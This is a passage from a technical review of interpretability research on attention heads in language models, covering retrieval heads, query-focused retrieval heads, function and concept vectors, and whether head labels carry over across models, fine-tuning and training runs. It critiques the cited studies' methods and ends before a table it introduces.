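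They take this as evidence that the active heads are irreplaceable. But 20 is more than the number of heads active at most steps, so masking that many usually removed all of them. The experiment shows that some fixed heads can partly compensate, as in other cases of self-repair, but not enough to make up for such a large loss. If a fixed pool of heads shared the work, masking 20 of them could have the same result.

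### Predicting which heads will retrieve

Lin and colleagues suggest that the model plans its retrieval ahead. They compared the hidden state (the final layer's vector at the last token) with the pattern of active heads at the same step and at later ones. They used canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted combination of each set of numbers that made the two combinations correlate most strongly. The highest correlation was 0.966 at the same step, 0.931 one step later and 0.915 two steps later.

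The method searches for the strongest relationship, so a high value is weaker evidence than it would be for two quantities chosen in advance. A simpler explanation than planning is that the hidden state indicates the model's position in the answer. Every answer follows much the same template, so this position would help predict which heads become active two tokens later. Comparing steps at the same position in the answer would control for this.

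They also trained a small network to identify the active heads from the final layer's hidden state. Its F1 scores were between 0.80 and 0.86 in the five models (1 would be perfect), but only for heads active at the same step. Those heads have already written their outputs into the residual stream by the time the final layer produces the hidden state, so the network may only be detecting those outputs. The result isn't evidence that the model represents in advance which heads it will use.

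### Questions that combine several facts

A needle test requires only copying, so Lin and colleagues repeated their experiments on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different passages. They replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of a head's attention that falls on the relevant facts:

$$S = \frac{\text{attention to the relevant facts}}{\text{attention to the context, without opening and recent tokens}}$$

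The heads' activity again varied during the answer, and masking the active ones again did more damage than masking fixed ones. The graded score avoids the problem of near-ties, but it can be high for a head that reads very little from the facts. For example, a head that puts 97% of its attention on opening and recent tokens, 2% on the facts and 1% elsewhere scores 0.67. Some variation is expected even from a fixed set of heads, because many words in an answer don't require a fact from the documents.

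The most practical test was whether a changing set of heads is better at finding useful text than a fixed set. The researchers hid the documents from the model while it answered. When a detector flagged a likely error, they used the attention of five heads to choose which passages to reveal, and the model rewrote the sentence. They chose the five heads with the trained network, from a fixed ranking, or at random. The table shows F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer, out of 100.

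| Model | Changing heads | Fixed heads | Fixed random heads | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 51.0 | 37.6 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.9 | 53.9 | 30.5 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8 | 34.3 | 28.0 | 29.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 38.4 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| Phi-4 mini | 26.9 | 25.1 | 11.1 | 23.3 |

Choosing the heads afresh instead of using a fixed list gained about five points in one model, lost about four in another and gained less than two in the rest, for an average gain of about one point. Both methods usually did much better than random heads, so a fixed list gives most of the benefit.

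The largest gain also depends on using exactly five heads. With ten heads in Llama 3.1 8B, F1 was 38.8 for changing heads, 37.7 for fixed ones and 37.1 for fixed random ones. Lin and colleagues say scores dropped overall because the model needs fewer than ten heads at one step. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that 13 heads are active at a typical step of the needle test.

### Different tasks and a test that could decide

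Comparing tasks gives stronger evidence that the retrieving heads vary with the question. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, calculated retrieval scores in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for two sets of questions about documents and for a citation task. They used cosine similarity to compare the scores between tasks. It is 1 if the heads' scores have the same proportions in both tasks and 0 if no head scores on both.

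The heads identified on the two question sets had similarities of 0.84 and 0.87 in the two models, compared with 0.44 to 0.74 between the question sets and the citation task. Within the citation task, finding the supporting passage and writing the document's number apparently depend on different heads, since the heads that attended to the passage and those that copied the number had similarities of only 0.08 and 0.07.

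However, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each task, which could have made the heads differ more than they would in one unchanged model. The training can't explain the contrast within the citation task, but the two scores there are calculated differently. A head gets credit for the passage if it copies any token from it, whereas the ordinary score is the share of the answer that the head copies.

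The evidence best supports the view that a model has a fairly stable pool of heads and uses different ones for different tokens and tasks. To test whether each step needs its own heads, researchers could train a predictor on other prompts, use it to predict from the hidden state at one step which heads will copy at the next, and mask those heads. As controls, they could mask the same number of heads at each step, taken either from the fixed ranking or from the heads active elsewhere in the same answer. If masking the predicted heads hurt performance clearly more than masking either control set, the choice of heads would matter at each step.

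Researchers could test whether a fixed pool of heads is enough by running the reverse experiment, in which only the top 100 heads can attend to the needle. If the model still copies the needle, a fixed pool is enough, even if different heads in it are active at different times.

### Choosing heads by their attention from the question

A fixed list can also perform poorly because researchers ranked the heads by the wrong behaviour. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that verbatim copying of artificial needles is a poor guide to how models find information in real documents. The paper selects heads by its own method and calls them QRHeads.

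The method looks at attention while the model reads the question, before it writes any of the answer. If $q$ is the question, $D^*$ the set of relevant passages and $A_h^{i \to j}$ the attention that head $h$ pays from question token $i$ to document token $j$, the head's score is

$$\mathrm{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{d \in D^*} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in d} A_h^{i \to j}$$

If a question has four tokens, and a head directs 50%, 30%, 20% and 20% of their attention to the relevant passage, the head's score for that question is the mean, 0.3. Zhang and colleagues average this score over a set of questions and keep the highest-scoring heads, usually 1% to 2% of the total. A head doesn't have to attend to the words of the answer, so the method requires questions with the relevant passages marked, but no written answers.

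The QRHeads were identified with either 70 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval test or 128 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the top 32 QRHeads were also among the top 32 original retrieval heads. The top 64 of each shared 32 heads.

Masking the top 32 QRHeads made Llama 3.1 8B fail almost completely on the needle test. Masking the top 32 original heads did much less damage, even though researchers select those heads using the needle test. In Qwen2.5 7B, the difference was clear with 16 heads masked but smaller with 32.

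The result also weakens Lin and colleagues' case against fixed lists. They used the same Llama model but masked only about 13 fixed heads, ranked by copying. Masking a longer list of heads, ranked differently, disabled retrieval even though the list stayed the same at every step.

The selected heads are fairly stable for one kind of question. When Zhang and colleagues used three separate samples of 128 questions from Natural Questions, any two of the resulting lists shared 50 to 57 of their top 64 heads. But the score averages over all the words in a question, which would hide changes from token to token. It also provides little evidence about which heads are active while the model writes its answer.

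### What query-focused heads gain in practice

Zhang and colleagues used the heads to search passages. They scored each passage by the chosen heads' average attention from the question to that passage, then subtracted its score when the question was just "N/A", because some passages attract attention whatever the question.

They compared several sets of heads in Llama 3.1 8B to see how much the choice matters. The BEIR column shows how near the top the method ranks relevant documents, scored out of 100 and averaged over search tasks from different subjects. The LongMemEval column shows the percentage of relevant passages that the method ranks in the top five.

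| Heads used | Questions used to find them | BEIR | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | none | 37.5 | 59.8 |
| All heads | none | 42.8 | 73.2 |
| Original retrieval heads | needle test | 43.4 | 81.5 |
| QRHeads | needle test | 46.8 | 83.4 |
| QRHeads | Natural Questions | 47.5 | 83.9 |
| QRHeads | LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 |

On BEIR, most of the gain over the original heads came from the new score, since QRHeads found on the needle test did nearly as well as those found on realistic questions. On LongMemEval, about half of the gain came from using realistic questions. The heads also worked on longer texts than those used to find them. At 128,000 tokens, heads found with 32,000 tokens of context retrieved 85.2% of the relevant LongMemEval passages, while heads found at the full length retrieved 85.6%.

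The re-ranking test used QRHeads to reorder 200 passages found by keyword search. With Llama 3.1 8B, QRHeads scored 49.7 on BEIR, compared with 48.5 for a similar method that uses all heads and 38.4 for keyword search alone. With Llama 3.1 70B, they scored 50.1, slightly below the 51.9 of a method that prompts the model to rank the passages in small groups. Re-ranking with QRHeads requires no text generation, while the prompting method requires more than 200 rounds of it.

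The researchers also tested whether a model answers better when given only the passages that its QRHeads select. Llama 3.2 3B improved from 28.1% to 48.6% on LongMemEval. But better retrieval evidently helps only if the model can reason about the passages. On CLIPPER, which tests whether models can judge claims about whole books, Llama 3.2 3B scored 24.4% with the selected passages and 25.2% with the whole book, although the selection included 94.6% of the relevant chapters. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 63.9% to 76.7%.

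A head can have a high QRscore without reliably distinguishing relevant documents from irrelevant ones, as *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) points out. Suppose one head gives 40% of its attention to the relevant document and 45% to an irrelevant one, while another gives them 30% and 2%. The first head has the higher QRscore but would rank the irrelevant document first. The paper therefore proposes a score that also penalizes attention to irrelevant documents.

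Of two later systems, *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) uses the same 16 heads for every question, while *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) chooses heads for each question, on the grounds that the useful ones can differ between questions.

Methods that use attention to find relevant text can select entirely different heads. *QRAE* (2026) compared the two heads it selected in a 7-billion-parameter model with those chosen by the QRHead method and found no overlap. Its heads ranked relevant text above irrelevant text 83% to 84% of the time, compared with 68% to 70% for the QRHeads and about 50% for random heads. The comparison used QRAE's rule for turning attention into a ranking, which may favour the heads selected to work with it.

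## Whether function vectors depend on the format of the prompt

Todd and colleagues built their antonym vector from prompts in which every answer is an English word straight after "A:". The vector might therefore represent the antonym relation in general, whatever the language or question format, or something narrower, such as "the next word is an English antonym". Either would produce antonyms in the tests described so far, but only the general relation would work when the answer should be a French word or the letter of a multiple-choice option.

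Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared the two possibilities in four models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B. They used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translations, past tenses, plurals, categories ("apple" to "fruit") and effects ("rain" to "wet"). They presented each relation in three formats:

- open-ended questions in English
- open-ended questions in another language, usually French
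- multiple-choice questions in English, where the prompt ends with an opening bracket and the model has to write a letter.

They used 50 prompts for each combination, or 1,050 in all. They chose function-vector heads by patching, as Todd and colleagues did, but averaged each head's effect over all three formats.

### Comparing a head's outputs across prompts

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, which scores each head in four steps:

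1. Record the head's output at the last token of every prompt.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the outputs for each pair of prompts.
3. Make a second table that has a 1 for every pair with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two tables.

With only four prompts, an invented head might give these similarities:

| | Antonym, open-ended | Antonym, multiple choice | Plural, open-ended | Plural, multiple choice |
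|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended | 1 | | | |
| Antonym, multiple choice | 0.8 | 1 | | |
| Plural, open-ended | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | |
| Plural, multiple choice | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

The second table has a 1 where the first has 0.8 and 0.7, the two pairs of prompts with the same relation, and a 0 for the other four pairs. The diagonal doesn't count, because it compares each prompt with itself. The rank correlation between the tables is 0.83, the highest possible in this example. If the second table marks pairs with the same format instead, the 1s line up with 0.3 and 0.4, and the correlation is 0. This head's output therefore depends on the relation and not on the format.

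The real calculation covers about 550,000 pairs of prompts for each head. Opiełka and colleagues add up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and call the sum a concept vector.

### One relation, nearly unrelated vectors

In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors for one relation were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity close to zero) between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors for different relations had an average similarity of 0.90 when the question type was the same. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but partly reflected the question type, with an average similarity of 0.55 between different relations in the same question type.

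The concept vectors group as they do partly because the researchers chose those heads for this property, using the same prompts. The result for function vectors is more informative because the patching method does not favour heads that respond to format.

One possible reason the function vectors differ is that a multiple-choice answer is a letter and an open-ended answer is a word. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues added multiple-choice prompts that list the options without letters and require the model to write the chosen word. The function vectors still grouped by format, so something else about multiple choice must also affect them, perhaps the need to compare the options.

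From the near-zero similarity, Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors contain no format-independent representation that a linear method could read. This doesn't follow. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part $f$ that depends only on the format and a part $c$ that depends only on the relation:

$$v = f + c$$

Suppose $f$ has length 3, $c$ has length 1, and all the different components are orthogonal. Two vectors with the same format and different relations then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, while two with the same relation and different formats have a similarity of 0.1. Antonym vectors from different formats would therefore look nearly orthogonal even though they contain the same antonym component. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing them would reveal this shared component.

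The similarities show that most of a function vector's direction depends on the format, but not whether a smaller part represents the relation itself.

### The same heads with different outputs

The heads that cause correct answers are mostly different from those whose outputs are stable across prompt formats. The table shows how many heads the two groups share when both groups are the same size.

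| Model | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The heads that rank highest for causing the right answer rarely rank highest for representing the relation stably, but the separation is weaker further down the lists. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, two random lists of 100 would share about 10 heads, and the real lists share nearly three times as many. The two properties are therefore somewhat related.

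In Llama 3.1 70B, three heads matter in all three formats, but their outputs change with the format. Opiełka and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each format to check whether the near-orthogonal vectors came from different heads, and found that these three were in the top ten every time. Within the multiple-choice prompts, the three heads' outputs grouped by relation. Between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, their outputs for the same relation were again nearly orthogonal.

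This is stronger evidence for the label on those three heads than for the full list. Six of the top ten heads for multiple choice were not in the top ten for either open-ended format, so a list made from one format would miss many of the heads that matter in another.

The researchers then patched across formats by taking a head's average output from correct prompts in one format and inserting it while the model processed an uninformative prompt in another. The last column shows how many of the five heads with the largest effects were also among the standard top five function-vector heads.

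| Output taken from | Inserted into | Largest average indirect effect | Standard heads in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 | 4 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

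None of the top five concept-vector heads appeared in any of the six lists. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function-vector heads are the main cause of correct answers in every format. The first four rows support this well, but the last two are weak evidence because hardly any head had an effect on multiple-choice prompts, and ranking such small effects may mostly reflect noise.

The second row also suggests that function vectors from different formats have something in common. A single head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct open-ended answer by 23 percentage points on average. That output must contain usable information about the relation, even though it is nearly orthogonal to the head's output on open-ended prompts. The two outputs may share a small component, as in the calculation above, or later layers may respond in the same way to two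 quite different vectors.

### Steering the answer to "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues compared the effects of the two kinds of vector on prompts that mix two tasks. Each prompt has three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, and two examples of translating English into French, followed by a new English word. Without intervention, the model tends to translate the word. The researchers added a vector for the first relation and measured how much the probability of that relation's answer rose.

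In one prompt, where the word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the first token of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most from each antonym vector.

| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
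| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The token "su" is probably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet" or "sugary", and the next largest gain was for "dou", which could be the start of "doux". The French function vector therefore produced an antonym, but in French, the language of the prompts it came from. The multiple-choice vector mostly produced punctuation from the multiple-choice format.

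Across relations, function vectors usually increased the likelihood of the right answer more when they were built from open-ended English prompts, which match the test prompts. Concept vectors had smaller effects that were more consistent across formats.

Function vectors built from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as those built from French prompts, so they seem to carry a general signal for a foreign language rather than for French specifically. The effect was clear only in the two larger models.

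The language of the answer also seems to come from the prompt rather than from the concept vector. When Opiełka and colleagues repeated the test with Spanish antonyms and translations from Spanish into English, concept vectors built from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms. The expected answer for "vivo" (alive), for example, is "muerto" (dead). If the vectors had encoded "English antonym", they should have steered the model towards an English word.

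The steering settings may exaggerate how much the format matters. In Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers added the outputs of five heads at ten times their normal strength, whereas Todd and colleagues added theirs at normal strength. This scaling also amplifies any part of the vector that represents brackets or French. That may be why the multiple-choice function vector mostly produced a bracket, even though patching one head's multiple-choice output at normal strength helped with open-ended answers. The steering tests also used only open-ended prompts, so they show that concept vectors can be built from several formats, but not that they can steer a multiple-choice answer.

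These findings don't contradict the earlier test, in which the answer was always the next word. A vector for "the next word is an English antonym" would work in all 20 templates from that test, and in most of the unfinished sentences that Todd and colleagues tried.

### Instructions instead of examples

A prompt can also state the task without giving examples, as in "Map a country to its capital city". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the patching method to such instructions. They had a larger model write instructions for about 50 tasks. They replaced the shuffled examples with random text, Wikipedia passages or instructions for other tasks, and looked for heads whose average output on the real instructions restored the correct answer.

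In the best models, adding a vector produced by this method to a prompt with neither instructions nor examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only seven heads in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Although this overlap is roughly ten times what chance would give, a list of function-vector heads found with examples still leaves out most of the leading heads for instructions.

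Part of the difference may arise because the two kinds of uninformative prompt leave the heads different information to restore. A prompt with ten shuffled examples still shows the kind of answer expected, while a passage from Wikipedia does not. Davidson and colleagues also note that their method's failure to find a common representation doesn't prove that none exists.

They tested whether the two vectors carry different information by adding both at once. This usually worked better than adding either alone, but in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so some of the gain comes from making the intervention stronger.

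Other heads do seem to carry a task signal that is present whether the prompt uses examples or instructions. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix and looked for words that describe the task. For prompts about capital cities, one head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "cities" and "towns" with both examples and instructions. For prompts about products and their makers, the same head gave "companies".

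The researchers call these lexical task heads. On average over 17 tasks, the instruction prompts and the example prompts shared 73% of them. The criterion is lenient, because a head qualifies if, in at least 10% of prompts, one of its top ten words is on a list for the task. In a stronger test, patching, the researchers averaged the heads' outputs over each kind of prompt, scaled them up and inserted them into prompts with no task information. Outputs from the two kinds of prompt had similar effects, recovering between about 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

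Two ways of prompting can therefore share a task signal that still causes correct answers, so the split between causal and stable heads is less general than the results of Opiełka and colleagues might suggest. But both kinds of prompt usually ask for the answer as the next word. Lexical task heads have not been shown to work in the harder case, where the answer format switches between words and multiple-choice letters.

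### Where in the prompt the vector forms

The format might matter so much because a usable task vector appears mainly where the model is about to answer. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested this in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using prompts of the form "Q: true A: false". They saved the whole residual-stream vector at each formatting token (the "Q", the colon after it, the line break, the "A" and the final colon) and inserted it at the matching token of a prompt with no examples.

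Vectors from the final colon, just before the answer, restored much of the models' accuracy on most of the 14 simple tasks, while vectors from the other tokens restored almost none. Yet a linear classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens once the prompt contained at least one full example. The tokens are the same in every task, so this information must have come from the surrounding words.

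The classifier's accuracy stayed high on nine tasks, such as reversing a list or choosing its first word, that all used the same vocabulary. This suggests that its success doesn't depend only on differences in vocabulary, though these could explain some of it on other tasks, since a prompt about countries contains different words from one about fruit.

The difference between identifying a task and triggering it is similar to the difference between concept vectors and function vectors. In both cases, the model contains stable information about the task, but this information does little by itself to make the model perform the task. Li and colleagues did not examine concept-vector heads, so we can't tell whether the same components are responsible.

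The division between tokens isn't absolute, since moving the vector from the colon after "Q" to the final colon partly restored performance on some tasks. The researchers also repeated the main experiment with function vectors, choosing the heads again for each token. In Qwen3 models, the vectors again worked mainly at the final colon. In Gemma 3, they could not get function vectors to work.

When an answer has several parts, function vectors are closely tied to the part that comes next. For example, if a prompt asks for the antonym of one word and the maker of a product, the vector at the final colon supports only the antonym, and the vector for the maker forms at the comma between the two answers. Inserting vectors from matching commas gave 20% to 46% accuracy on the next part, while inserting vectors from the colon gave less than 1%.

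This makes the narrower description of a function vector more plausible. The model must produce a word after the final colon of an open-ended prompt and a letter after the opening bracket of a multiple-choice prompt, so a vector that prepares the next output will differ between the two. The difference between words and letters can't be the full explanation, because the vectors still grouped by format when multiple-choice answers were words.

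A study of negation gives a further, indirect reason to consider the output. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tried to build vectors for two tasks in GPT-J and Qwen3 4B. The first was to find the negating word in a sentence such as "I do not call customer service often". The second was to find the words that the negation affects, which the model had to copy out, enclose in brackets or identify by their last word alone.

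The vectors recovered about 90% of correct answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3 when the task was to find the negating word, but only 0% to 50% when it was to find the affected words, depending on the model and the output format. Several of these outputs are long, and Li and colleagues found that restored tasks often fade during long answers. But the vectors also worked poorly when the answer was a single word, so the task itself may be harder to capture. Yanaka and Yamamoto did not compare the vectors from different formats, so we can't tell from their results whether the formats share a representation.

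### Causing an answer without being abstract

Researchers who use function vectors can reply that these findings don't contradict the original claim. Todd and colleagues defined the vectors by their effect, and a vector can cause a model to do a task without representing the task abstractly. Some dependence on format is useful, because a model needs more than the instruction to find an antonym to select between "sweet", "doux" and "b".

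This reply is stronger because concept vectors had little effect on prompts with no examples, and patching did not identify their heads as causes of correct answers. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. They present the two as different parts of the model's processing rather than as alternatives.

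The reply supports the label "function-vector head" but not the common view that a function vector is the model's concept of a task. For example, someone who monitors a model for a task by looking for the task's function vector could miss it when a user poses the task as a multiple-choice question.

It also leaves open what concept-vector heads do. They might detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which then prepare an answer in the right format. They might also be a backup that the model rarely needs. Both kinds of head lie in similar layers, so their positions don't show which explanation is right. Researchers could ablate the concept-vector heads and check whether the outputs of function-vector heads in later layers lose information about the relation. Such a loss would make the first explanation more likely.

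## Whether the labels carry over to other models

A researcher who has found ten retrieval heads in one model might make three claims about other models. The first is that another model also has heads that pass the retrieval test. The second is that those heads do the same work, so removing them hurts performance on the same tasks. The third is that a chat version of the original model has kept the same ten heads. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a head can pass the same test in two models but affect the answer in only one.

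### Heads that pass the same test

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. For each model, they reported the successor score of its best head. These results are unlikely to be luck, even with several hundred heads to choose from, because a head that ranks items at random scores far below the threshold.

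Some models, such as GPT-2 Large, have no successor head. The smaller GPT-2 Small and the larger GPT-2 XL both have one, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Successor heads also vary in how far they generalize. When Gould and colleagues tested them on Roman numerals, which the original score leaves out, those in the larger Pythia models scored high, but those in the original Llama 7B did poorly.

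The evidence for a shared mechanism covers fewer models than the evidence for successor heads. Gould and colleagues conclude that successor heads use similar mod-10 features "in all cases", but they show these features in Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and a retrained medium-sized GPT-2, not in any Llama model. There appears to be no comparable survey of successor heads in current open models. Elhelo and Geva's weight test for consecutive years comes closest, but it gave no result for Llama 3.1 because of the tokenizer.

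The evidence from recent models is stronger for retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues found them in all four model families they tested, both in dense models with 6 to 34 billion parameters and in Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Later studies found retrieval heads in Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) looks for them in models that read images as well as text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 16 retrieval heads scored between 46 and 59 on four measures of how well they ranked relevant material, while 16 randomly chosen heads scored between 20 and 39.

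Part of this universality follows from the architecture. In a transformer, only attention heads carry information from one position to another, so any model that can repeat a needle must have heads that carry it forward. Wu and colleagues limit their claim to models that can repeat the text accurately. The more informative findings are that a few heads do most of the retrieval and that they attend to each word just as the model writes it, because the architecture guarantees neither.

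Researchers have also found function-vector heads in several model families, in models as large as Llama 2 70B. Yin and Steinhardt found that the difference between the effects of removing these heads and removing induction heads grew with model size, so the label may describe large models better than small ones.

### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Wu and colleagues compared the retrieval scores of base models with those of models derived from them. The scores had a correlation above 0.8. The derived models cover several kinds of further training:

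| Base model | Derived model | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B 80K | Further training on long texts |
| Yi 6B | Yi 6B 200K | Further training on long texts |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | Training to follow instructions and human preferences |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Training to follow instructions and human preferences |
| Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | Conversion to a mixture of experts |

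The last row is less certain, because Wu and colleagues only presume that Mixtral's developers built it from Mistral 7B. They also list Llama 2 13B and Yi 34B as variants of the smaller models in their families, but these are separate, larger models, so they couldn't have inherited individual heads from them.

The high correlations make sense because further training often changes attention weights very little. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared one layer before and after further training of a base model, in three model families, and found that the attention weights had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to 1.000. With weights this similar, head 19 in layer 16 of a chat model will probably do much the same as the same head in its base model.

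A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation in one model's scores unexplained by the other's, since 0.8 squared is 0.64. Most heads score near zero in both models, so the correlation depends heavily on the few strongest heads. A head that scores 0.12 in the parent could fall to 0.08 in the chat model and lose its label without noticeably affecting the correlation. The parent's list is therefore a good starting point, but heads near the threshold need retesting in the chat model.

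### Why head numbers can't be compared between families

Wu and colleagues found correlations below 0.1 between model families, which they attribute to different pretraining recipes. But these low correlations are weak evidence that the families have different retrieval heads, because the calculation pairs heads by their index numbers.

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary. The layer adds the outputs of its heads together, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If $\pi$ is any reordering of the heads in layer $\ell$, then

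$$\sum_j a_{\ell\,\pi(j)} = \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) derives, for the full attention formula, that reordering the heads in a layer leaves its output unchanged if each head keeps its own query, key, value and output weights. In many current models, several heads share keys and values, and *LEMON* (2026) points out that the reordering must then also keep those heads grouped together.

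Suppose two models each have one layer with four heads, and one head in each model is a strong retrieval head:

| Head number | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is −0.33, even though the models could be identical apart from how their heads are numbered. Swapping heads 0 and 2 in model B would raise the correlation to 1 without changing its output.

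The same reasoning gives the correlation to expect in a full model. If two models have exactly the same scores in every layer but number their heads in random order, the expected correlation is

$$\frac{\text{variance of the layer averages}}{\text{variance of all the head scores}}$$

Suppose a model has 32 layers of 32 heads, and 16 of those layers each have one head that scores 0.8, while every other head scores zero. Individual scores vary much more than the layer averages, which are either 0.025 or 0. The formula gives about 0.02, so even two functionally identical models would usually have a correlation well below 0.1.

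*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* shows the same effect in real weights. Randomly renumbering the heads of the further-trained models did not change what the models compute, but it lowered the similarity between their attention weights and those of the base models from at least 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15. The correlation between a base model and its variant is meaningful only because further training starts from the base model's weights and keeps the head numbering.

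Swapping layers would change the model because each layer takes the output of earlier layers as input. But layer 16 is halfway through a 32-layer model and only a fifth of the way through an 80-layer one. *LEMON* therefore treats absolute layer numbers as having no fixed meaning across models of different depths. A better comparison between model families would use the share of heads above the threshold, the relative depth of those heads and the effect of removing them.

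### Training the same model twice

Comparing model families also requires knowing how much heads vary between training runs with the same architecture and data. If each run produces different heads, a difference between Llama and Qwen may have little to do with their architectures or data.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured this by training small GPT-style models from different random starting weights, with 50 copies of each two-, four- or eight-layer model and five copies of each 12-layer model. Heads with the same number in two copies need not do the same job, so the researchers compared each head with every head in the same layer of another copy and kept the best match. They measured similarity by the cosine between the heads' attention patterns on 100 prompts.

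In one eight-layer model, the average match was close to 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable in the deeper models, and the matches worsened as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Both results are reasons for caution about the labels, because many function-vector heads are in the early-middle layers and retrieval heads work on prompts thousands of tokens long. However, the largest model had only 124 million parameters, and Bali and colleagues did not score any head for retrieval, succession or function vectors.

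Bali and colleagues' similarity measure may also hide some differences between heads. Two heads that both put 90% of their attention on the first token will look alike even if they use the remaining 10% quite differently, and the measure ignores what the heads write. A poor match doesn't mean that the copies compute different things, because several heads could divide the same computation differently. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, although Bali and colleagues measured its similarity differently.

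Training choices can also affect how stable the heads are. Models trained with AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, had more stable heads than those trained with Adam, at least among the deeper models and those without MLPs. The two groups predicted text almost equally well.

The layer where a head appears can also vary between copies of the same model. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, examined nine copies of Pythia-14M trained from different starting weights. They looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous word, such as "lamb", to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". The strongest such head was in layer 3 in about half the copies and in layer 4 in the others.

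The timing was more consistent. In every copy, attention to the clarifying word changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, also found that previous-token heads appeared at similar points in training across copies of this model. So researchers could reasonably expect a new copy to develop the same type of head at about the same time, but not in the same place.

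### One procedure on four tasks and three models

Xu tested whether heads with the same attention pattern do the same work in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

The models did four tasks:

- Indirect objects: the earlier task about Mary and John, in which the model has to choose "John" over the repeated name, "Mary".
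- Greater-than: after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two digits above 32 are correct.
- Successor sequences: the model continues five consecutive days, months, ordinal words or numbers.
- Variable binding: after "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in", the answer is "Paris".

For each task, Xu chose heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy. The candidates included general types, such as previous-token and induction heads, and heads that attend to the word a particular task seems to require. As a control for the main task-specific tests, Xu drew ten random sets of heads of the same size from the same layers. The table lists what Xu considers the main cause in each case, with the change in accuracy in percentage points.

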